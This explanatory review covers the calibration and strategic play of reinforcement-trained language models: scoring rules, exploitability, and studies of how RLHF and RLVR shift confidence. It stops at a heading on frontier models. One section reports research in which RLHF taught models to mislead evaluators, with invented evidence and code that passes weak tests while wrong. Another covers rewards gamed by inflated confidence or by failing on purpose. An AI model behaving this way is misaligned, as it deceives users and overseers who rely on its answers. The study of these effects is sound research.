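# Calibration and strategic failures of reinforcement-trained language models in adversarial settings

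## What do calibration and strategic failure mean?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually complete its training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a procedure scores them, and training shifts the model toward the kinds of answers that scored well. Such models now negotiate, debate, play poker and take roles in simulated crises, often against people or other models with opposing interests. In these settings, it matters whether a model judges its own chances correctly and whether an opponent can exploit how it plays.

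Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. A strategic failure is a choice with a worse expected result, by the standard of the model's task, than another choice the model could have made. The definition uses the expected result rather than the actual one because a bad call in poker can still win the hand.

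Three claims about these models each need separate evidence: that a failure occurs, that it worsens the model's results, and that reinforcement learning caused it. For example, a model may be very overconfident about trivia without this hurting its results in a game, and a model that loses at poker may have played just as badly before reinforcement learning.

### From base model to reinforcement learning

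Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and what kind of year 2009 was.

Instruction tuning comes next. The model is still trained to predict the next piece of text, but the text is now a chosen set of questions with good answers, so it learns to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. The Allen Institute for AI made Tülu 3 405B from Llama 3.1 by instruction tuning and further stages. Tülu answers the 2006 prompt in two sentences and stops.

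Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then works on the quality of the replies. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such comparisons a second model, the reward model, learns to give any answer a single score $r$, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people would pick:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

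If two answers get equal scores, the reward model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. If one scores 1 point higher, it predicts that people will pick that answer about 73% of the time. The language model then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this approach in 2022, using human comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000. The score is only a proxy for what people want, as Lambert stresses, and a model can over-optimise it. If the people comparing answers like a confident tone, the reward model may give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct.

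Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker. *PAEC* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, describes how this works in mathematics, where a response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In a game or a negotiation, the checker can read the number of chips won or the price agreed. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, dates the name to that project in autumn 2024 and credits DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, with popularizing the method.

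Two algorithms for updating the model recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes an answer more likely if its reward is above a learned estimate and less likely if it is below, and it clips each step so that one batch of answers cannot change the model much. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, drops the learned estimate and compares several answers to the same prompt. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

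A reward based only on whether an answer is right gives a model no credit for knowing how likely it is to be right. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a proven answer, and "I don't know" gets the same reward as an error, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that current training and benchmarks reward confident guessing for this reason. Their argument is a reason to suspect that confidence shifts in training, but only measurement can show whether it does.

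A post-trained model is a base model that has been through instruction tuning and preference or reinforcement training. It has usually been through several of these stages, and recent recipes interleave them. Tülu 3, for example, was trained on about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs, and then some 10,000 prompts using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Comparing a base model with its post-trained version therefore involves three or more changes at once, so the comparison can't show which of them caused a difference.

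### Where confidence shows

A model's confidence can appear in its token probabilities, its words or its behaviour. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these three are not interchangeable.

Token probabilities come with the machinery. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

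$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at step $t$. The product of the token probabilities is tiny for long answers, so researchers often correct for length, and that choice affects the confidence they measure.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence level a model writes, such as "80%", when someone asks how sure it is. For instruction-tuned models, this number is sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities and sometimes worse. People and other programs that deal with a model see only its text, so the stated number is the one that influences them in a negotiation or debate.

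Hedging, refusing to answer, and the size of a bet are less direct signs of confidence. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), people and models guessed which type of box hid a coin and staked a share of their points on the guess. People staked around a quarter of their points when the odds were nearly even, and considerably more as the odds improved. The models varied their stakes much less. Two of them staked around 90% whatever the odds, while another typically stayed under 30%. Stakes that don't change with the odds are hard to interpret by themselves, because the model may have failed to notice that the odds had changed, or it may have noticed and bet the same anyway.

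From here on, "belief" means a probability that a model states, that its behaviour implies, or that researchers decode from its internal activity. This definition does not assume that models have an inner life.

### Measuring calibration, and why a good score can be worthless

The commonest measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

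$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. The flat model assigns 70% confidence to every answer. The discerning model assigns 90% to 60 answers, 54 of which are right, and 40% to the other 40, 16 of which are right. The overconfident model assigns 95% to every answer. The table also includes AUROC, another common measure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

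| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Discerning | 90% on sixty, 40% on forty | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Overconfident | 95% on all | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The flat model has a perfect ECE, but a user cannot tell which of its answers are safer to rely on. With the discerning model, the user can pick out sixty answers, of which only six are wrong. Gopalan and Hu (2025) make the general point in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, that a predictor that always states the average is perfectly calibrated, and so is the best possible predictor. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, adds that a program can reach an ECE of zero while ignoring its input. ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins, so small differences between published values mean little.

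The Brier score separates the flat model from the discerning one because it is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states its true probability. If the true chance is $q$ and the model states $p$, its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and only $p = q$ removes the first term. Over a whole set of forecasts the score splits in the same way, into a penalty for miscalibration and a remainder that depends on how well the forecasts sort likely from unlikely. For the overconfident model the two parts are 0.0625 and 0.21. *V-ECE* (2026) recounts that forecasting researchers established this split, into calibration and refinement, for every proper score. A high Brier score alone does not prove overconfidence, since hard questions raise it too.

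Calibration is still useful in its own right for making decisions. Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9, then carrying it is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can do no better than to treat it as the true probability and apply the 10% rule. With a miscalibrated forecast, the same rule gives the wrong answer on some days.

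Calibration is a guarantee on average over a population of cases. Gopalan and Hu note that a predictor of disease can be calibrated over all patients but badly off for those with one particular medical history. This is a greater problem against an opponent than in weather forecasting, because an opponent can seek out the cases where the forecaster is weak. If a model's confidence is sound over poker hands in general but far too high against a large bet on the last card, an opponent who finds this out will make large bets on the last card, and the model's good average calibration won't protect it.

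### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

In game theory, a strategy is a rule for choosing actions, and a mixed strategy chooses among them at random with fixed probabilities. A best response is a strategy that gets the best average result against a given opposing strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. If both sides play equilibrium strategies in such a game, each player's average result is fixed, and this result is called the value of the game.

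In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0 and the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Take a player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The best response is to play paper every time. Half the rounds are then rock against paper, which the player loses; a quarter are ties; and in the last quarter the player's scissors win:

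$$0.5 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (+1) = -0.25$$

The player loses a quarter of a point per round. That number is the strategy's exploitability, the distance by which it falls below the value of the game against a best response. In symbols, where $v^*$ is the value and $u$ the player's average earnings,

$$e(\sigma) = v^* - u(\sigma, \mathrm{BR}(\sigma))$$

A player with an exploitability of 0.25 may lose less than that in practice. Against an opponent who picks at random, the rock-heavy player breaks even on average. The player loses on average only if the opponent happens to favor paper or learns to.

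A player who counters an opponent's habit can be countered in turn. The equilibrium player cannot lose on average to anyone, but wins nothing on average from the rock-heavy player. A player who always plays paper wins the quarter point, but would lose a full point every round to someone who switched to scissors. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on programs that adapt to their opponents, describes this as a trade-off between safety and exploitation, because a best response to a wrong model of the opponent can be highly exploitable. Failing to exploit a weak opponent and being exploitable are separate failures, and fixing one can make the other worse.

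Published exploitability figures need care because papers define the term differently. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), a paper on poker algorithms, adds up both players' shortfalls, while *Approximate exploitability* (2020) divides that sum by the number of players. In *Game of Thoughts* (2025), Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues define exploitability as what a player could gain by changing its own strategy while the opponent's stays the same. They found that simply asking Llama-2-70B for a move produced easily exploitable play in several games.

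Exact figures are also available only for small games. In a hidden-information game, where players cannot see some relevant facts, such as the opponent's cards, the calculation has to cover the whole tree of possible situations. This is feasible for Leduc Hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards and 936 distinguishable situations. *Approximate exploitability* puts two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at about $10^{160}$ decision points, which is far too many. For games that large, researchers have to play actual opponents against the model and measure how much they win. This can prove that a strategy is exploitable but not that it is safe, since a better opponent might win more.

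Equilibrium is a poorer standard outside zero-sum games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation would. A model that departs from this equilibrium has not obviously made a mistake. Bargaining and international crises also mix shared and opposed interests, so losses in them need to be measured differently, for example against the money a better bargainer would have obtained.

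### How a wrong belief becomes a loss

A poker player faces a bet. To call costs 50 chips if the hand loses and brings in 150 if it wins, while folding costs nothing more. With a chance $p$ of winning, the average result of calling is

$$150p - 50(1-p) = 200p - 50$$

The expected gain from calling is zero at $p = 0.25$, so calling is better than folding only when the chance of winning is above 25%. A player who estimates the chance at 40% expects to gain 30 chips and calls. If the true chance is 15%, the call loses 20 chips on average. Over a hundred such hands, the player expects to win 3,000 chips but loses about 2,000.

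The loss arises because the belief and the truth lie on opposite sides of the 25% threshold for calling. A player who believes the chance of winning is 65% when it is 40% is wrong by the same 25 points but loses nothing by the error, because calling is right either way. Underconfidence can be just as harmful as overconfidence. A player who believes the chance is 15% when it is 40% will fold and give up an average gain of 30, a loss that is easy to miss because no chips change hands. The same miscalibration on a list of questions can therefore lead to different losses, depending on how often the belief and the truth fall on opposite sides of a decision threshold. An opponent who sets the size of the bet has some control over that threshold.

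### One bad call, four explanations

Several faults could have caused that call with a 15% chance of winning, and a record of wins and losses does not show which.

The simplest error is a false belief, as when the player thought the chance was 40%. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, looked for such errors in three fairly small instruction-tuned models that played five hidden-information games. At each decision, they asked the model in a separate query what it thought the opponent was hiding, and compared its answer with the correct inference about an opponent who plays the equilibrium. The models would have had to move between 25% and 29% of their probability between possibilities to match that inference. However, a model can make a false statement even when its internal activity contains the correct information. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs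 Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple linear readouts, called probes, on the internal activity of open models during games. In four of five tests, the probes recovered hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models reported them in words.

The player may instead have correctly put the chance at 15% and called anyway. In that case the belief was sound, but the player didn't act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three simple cases where a model correctly reported that the way ahead was blocked and then chose to go that way. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models become more careful when the penalty for errors rises. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining scores 0, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 90%. The models mostly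 kept answering under heavy penalties, and scored much lower than they would have by using their own stated confidence to decide when to abstain. In the games of Sobotka and colleagues, choosing the best action given the beliefs that the probes decoded would have improved the payoff about 95% of the time.

Evidence for this second fault is hard to interpret. Kingston and colleagues obtained the belief and the action from separate queries, and they point out that a mismatch may mean that the model ignored its stated belief or that it acted on a different belief it never stated. Probes raise a similar doubt, because the model may not be able to use information that a researcher can decode from it.

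A predictable strategy is a different kind of fault, because it may not show in any single decision. If the player always calls in this spot, an opponent who notices will stop bluffing and bet only strong hands, which may be why the chance of winning fell to 15%. The player can prevent this by varying their play, as in rock-paper-scissors. A model's predictability may come partly from how people run it. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Kingston and colleagues examined 46 combinations of model, game and opponent, and at a temperature of zero, the model's action never changed with the state of the game in 16 of them. At a temperature of 0.2, the number fell to 5, though the models and their training were the same.

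Last, the player may have wanted something other than chips, such as to see the opponent's cards, keep the game friendly, or avoid looking timid. To an observer, pursuing a goal other than winning looks much like incompetence. Whether it is a failure depends on the task. A model that splits the proceeds evenly has failed if it was told to get the seller the highest price, but has done well if it was told to settle a dispute. Likewise, holding fire in a simulated crisis is an error only if the task rewards firing.

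Experimenters do not always make the model's goal clear. Kempinski and colleagues' general prompt template first describes the model as a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, then instructs it to care only about maximising its gains, so a model that cooperates has arguably followed half of the prompt. Sobotka and colleagues are clearer in their repeated games, telling the model that all the players, including itself, want to maximise their points. When a test includes no such statement, a generous move is evidence of how the model behaves, but calling it a failure requires a further argument about what the model was supposed to do.

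## Does reinforcement learning make models overconfident?

Overconfidence is easiest to detect on plain questions, because no opponent is trying to mislead the model and each answer is either right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for the finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt this calibration even when they improve accuracy.

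That finding combines the effects of all the stages of post-training. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration after each stage, starting from Meta's LLaMA-7B. They tested the model on continuing ordinary text, naming people and things in Wikipedia passages, and answering multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability of its next token as its confidence. Instruction tuning generally raised the calibration error, and longer tuning raised it further. Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, harmed calibration the most. OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, did less harm at the same size, perhaps because its examples are more varied. Zhu and colleagues then ran PPO on the Alpaca-tuned model for three passes over the data, and the calibration error did not rise significantly.

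Both findings can be true, because a comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training includes any harm that instruction tuning did to calibration. If GPT-4 resembled LLaMA-7B, instruction tuning did most of the harm. Part of that harm may come from the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation attributes it to them than when it attributes the same answer to the user.

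However, the LLaMA experiment is weak evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration. GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the answers used to train the reward model. The PPO run also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. In the same paper, LoRA also kept calibration nearly constant during instruction tuning, with changes often around 0.001, while full fine-tuning made it visibly worse. LoRA may therefore explain why calibration barely changed during RLHF. The experiment also measured only token probabilities, not the confidence that a model expresses in words.

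### Reward models give confident answers higher scores

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two pairs of public models, each with one version from before preference training and one from after. The models answered common-sense questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions spread their ratings over the scale, while the later versions gave mostly high ones.

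To find out why, Leng and colleagues tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They added a confidence score to each answer, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low, so it carried no information about quality. When two versions of an answer differed only in their confidence scores, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse answer had a high one, the reward models picked the worse answer far more often than they had without the confidence scores.

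Explicit confidence scores are rare in reward models' training data, so this bias probably generalises from something else in the comparisons, such as raters' preference for confident wording. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to add "Confidence: 10" to every answer, which raises its reward without making its answers more accurate.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. PPO-M changes the reward model. It fine-tunes the reward model on copies of the same answers with high and low confidence scores, so that high confidence earns more on the better answer of a pair and low confidence earns more on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its score. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average of recent scores, $\Delta$. With stated confidence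 $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

If an answer scores 1 point above the average, full confidence adds 1 point to its reward and zero confidence subtracts 1 point. For an answer 1 point below the average, the signs flip. This rule punishes confidence in bad answers, but it is not a proper scoring rule because the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$. A model that expects an above-average score therefore does best to state 100%, even if it is far from sure.

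The table gives the results for Llama3-8B when it answered the common-sense questions directly, without writing out its reasoning first.

| Training | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.208 | 71.8% |
| PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.222 | 77.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 77.0% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration compared with the instruction-tuned model, but their figures for Llama3-8B mostly show the opposite. Across six datasets and two prompt styles, PPO lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of twelve cases, and accuracy rose in most of them. For Mistral-7B, their other model, the changes were mostly small and went in both directions.

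The third row of the table is the better evidence for the mechanism. This run used the ordinary reward model, but a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored responses that included stated confidence. ECE was higher than under ordinary PPO in nine of the twelve Llama3-8B cases. If each model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives about 93% for the instruction-tuned model, about 94% for the ordinary PPO model, and almost 100% for the model trained with confidence prompts.

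Both corrections kept most of PPO's gains in general ability. The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was 7.34 before PPO, 8.00 after it, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. The corrections did not make the models well calibrated on hard material. When Llama3-8B answered school maths problems without writing out the steps, it got about one in ten right, and its ECE was still 0.80 under PPO-C.

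### RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing

An answer can also sound too confident without containing a number. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on human approval produces answers that people wrongly accept. The researchers tuned one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then trained both with reinforcement learning (PPO). They compared each model just before and just after PPO, so any difference comes from the reinforcement learning.

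In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

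PPO raised approval in every setup but barely changed how often the models were right.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward from judgments of this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

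The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the rise. After PPO with the reward model built for the reading task, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They also became more confident in their mistakes. After PPO, the reading model defended wrong choices by selecting evidence from the passage or inventing it. The programming model wrote less readable code that could pass all the evaluators' tests and still be wrong.

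The evaluators had limited time, and more would presumably have helped them. Their error rate on the reading task was also high even before PPO.

The harm came from the gap between what the reward measured and what was correct. Human approval is a common source of such a gap, but not the only one. The programming reward did not use a learned reward model and was in effect RLVR with a poor checker. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. The study counted a program as correct only if it passed every test, about 34 on average, so a checker that ran them all would not have rewarded incorrect programs that fooled the evaluators.

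### What a right-or-wrong reward does to confidence

A perfect checker closes that gap but does nothing for stated confidence. If a model under RLVR has a chance $p$ of being right and states a confidence of $q$, its expected reward is

$$1 \times p + 0 \times (1-p) = p$$

The reward does not depend on the stated confidence $q$, so a model that says it is 99% sure of a wild guess gets the same reward as one that says 20%. Most benchmarks reward guessing in the same way. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose penalizing confident errors more than admissions of ignorance.

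The reward does put pressure on token probabilities. Suppose that on some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. If it answers A with probability $a$, its expected reward is

$$0.6a + 0.4(1-a) = 0.4 + 0.2a$$

This is highest at $a = 1$. Training therefore pushes the model's token probability for A towards 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time. The model has learned the best way to answer, but its token probabilities no longer show how often it is right.

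Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a stronger version of this argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, claiming that without a term that rewards variety, the best policy under RLVR puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof shows only that a policy earns the same reward however it divides its probability among correct responses. This weaker result still explains why confidence rises, because the reward gives a model no reason to keep any probability on answers it expects to be wrong.

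Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on maths problems and found that it became more overconfident on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

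These two figures match the paper's averages for token probabilities over five maths benchmarks, so the run is probably evidence about token probabilities and not about the confidence the model states. When Ma and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number, ECE on the five benchmarks fell after GRPO, from 0.435 to 0.372, while accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. But the stated numbers became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, close to the 0.50 that random numbers would give.

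ECE also fell while confidence rose in two other studies. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B separately on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and on maths problems from Big-Math. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) used Big-Math to train Qwen3-8B and a Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Both teams measured the models' stated confidence before and after RLVR, on tasks similar to the training data and on unfamiliar ones.

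| Model and training data | Accuracy, similar tasks | ECE, similar tasks | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, Big-Math | 55.6% → 66.6% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 51.4% → 47.2% | 0.34 → 0.48 |
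| Llama-8B, Big-Math | 33.2% → 59.5% | 0.63 → 0.35 | 46.0% → 40.5% | 0.44 → 0.53 |

In all four runs, ECE improved on familiar tasks and got worse on unfamiliar ones. In the HotpotQA run, for example, the model after RLVR was wrong 37% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. We would expect these figures if the model reported about 100% confidence in every answer. Its accuracy and ECE before training imply an average confidence of about 93%, so confidence rose by about 7 points on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Accuracy rose by 23 points on familiar questions, which more than offset the extra confidence, but it hardly changed on unfamiliar ones, so the extra confidence there added to the calibration error.

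The runs by Damani and colleagues are good evidence on causes because they began reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without instruction tuning. The model's stated confidence was already close to the maximum before training, so RLVR did not create the overconfidence, though it did remove what little variation there was.

### Adding a reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues repaired the reward by subtracting a Brier penalty from it, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

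$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$. A wrong answer at 90% earns $-0.81$, and a wrong answer at 10% earns only $-0.01$. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right and negative otherwise, so an accurate confidence gives the highest expected reward for any given answer. That reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best to give the answer that is most likely to be right. At a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and claiming 100% earns 0.40. At a 50% chance, stating 50% earns 0.25 on average and claiming 100% earns 0.

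The second property, that the reward still favors accurate answers, depends on the separate reward for correctness. Without it, the best expected Brier penalty is $-p(1-p)$, which is zero whether the answer is certain to be right ($p=1$) or certain to be wrong ($p=0$). A model could then get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues raise this objection to earlier methods that trained on calibration alone.

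Keeping the reward for correctness is not enough if the penalty has no limit. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, and using it in place of the Brier penalty gives an honest model an expected reward of

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is $0.5 - 0.693$, or about $-0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0, so the model does better by failing on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Raising the reward for correctness shrinks this range but can't eliminate it, because for a small enough $p$ the logarithmic penalty always outweighs the reward. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 for a correct answer is enough to offset it. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also work if they are bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough.

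RLCR worked well on tasks like the training data. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with RLVR, while accuracy was 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On maths, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with RLVR, while accuracy was 72.7% and 72.9%. When the model answered the same question several times, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave better accuracy than a plain majority vote.

Part of the improvement could have come from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty, which RLVR does not do. Damani and colleagues checked this by adding the analysis to the RLVR model and removing it from the RLCR model. RLVR with the analysis still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA, while RLCR without it had 0.09, so most of the gain came from the reward.

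Calibration is again weakest on unfamiliar material. On six other question sets, the model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.21, far better than the 0.46 under RLVR but too high for its confidence to be reliable. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. An opponent could exploit this by choosing unfamiliar subjects, though none of these tests included one.

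### The cost in accuracy

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR caused almost no loss of accuracy on the tasks they trained for. Later groups used RLCR as a baseline and found larger losses. Ma and colleagues measured 40.0% accuracy on the 2024 AIME after GRPO and 32.8% after RLCR. In Lee and Lee's tests, the distilled Llama model scored 59.5% on maths after RLVR and 52.1% after RLCR. The AIME result is somewhat uncertain because the exam has only 30 problems and Ma and colleagues averaged just four attempts at each.

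Some of the gap also comes simply from asking the model for its confidence. On the five benchmarks Ma and colleagues used, the GRPO model scored 60.4% when it just answered and 57.4% when the prompt also asked for its confidence. RLCR, which always states a confidence, scored 56.5%. On average, then, about three of the four points between GRPO and RLCR also appear when a model with no calibration training is asked for its confidence.

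Ma and colleagues nevertheless argue that the conflict between accuracy and calibration is inherent. If a model's more confident responses tend to be correct more often, training that makes correct responses more likely also raises its average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model means lowering that average, so the two goals require opposing changes to the same weights. Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), gives the reasoning and answer tokens the usual reward for correctness, and rewards the tokens that state confidence for being close to a target. The target is halfway between this answer's correctness score and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question.

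DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy at 60.8% and had an ECE of 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. However, its reward has a theoretical flaw because it uses the absolute distance to the target rather than the squared distance. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and its group of attempts reflects this, the target is 0.85 when the answer is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. The model then minimises the average distance by stating 85% confidence, not 70%. The measured calibration was still good, but the theorem that Ma and colleagues give in support of DCPO assumes a proper scoring rule, and a reward based on absolute distance is not proper.

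Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, keeps the RLCR reward but also has the model give a number for its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the model loses reward if its confidence in the answer differs from its confidence in the reasoning. When the answer is wrong, it loses reward for being confident in the reasoning. The table compares the three rewards on maths and unfamiliar tasks.

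| Model and tasks | RLVR: accuracy, ECE | RLCR: accuracy, ECE | RL-ARC: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar | 47.2%, 0.48 | 51.0%, 0.22 | 51.6%, 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, maths | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |
| Llama-8B, unfamiliar | 40.5%, 0.53 | 42.1%, 0.28 | 43.3%, 0.19 |

Adding a calibration reward lowers accuracy on the trained task by about half a point for Qwen3-8B, but for the Llama model the drop is 7.4 points with RLCR and 2.8 with RL-ARC. On unfamiliar tasks, both calibration rewards gave higher accuracy and lower ECE than RLVR. A developer who cares only about the score on the trained task has a reason to leave calibration out, but that reason is weaker for a model that will be used on questions unlike its training data.

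Calibrating a reward model is a different goal from calibrating the language model it trains. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. The judge, which their own company built, had an expected calibration error of 0.074 on the answers produced during training. The trained model did about as well on a maths benchmark as one trained with the answer key (76.8% against 76.9%). On problems that the model mostly failed, the judge was overconfident, with an average estimate of 0.28 when only 17% of answers were right. These results don't show whether the trained model's own confidence became better calibrated.

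### Little is public about frontier models

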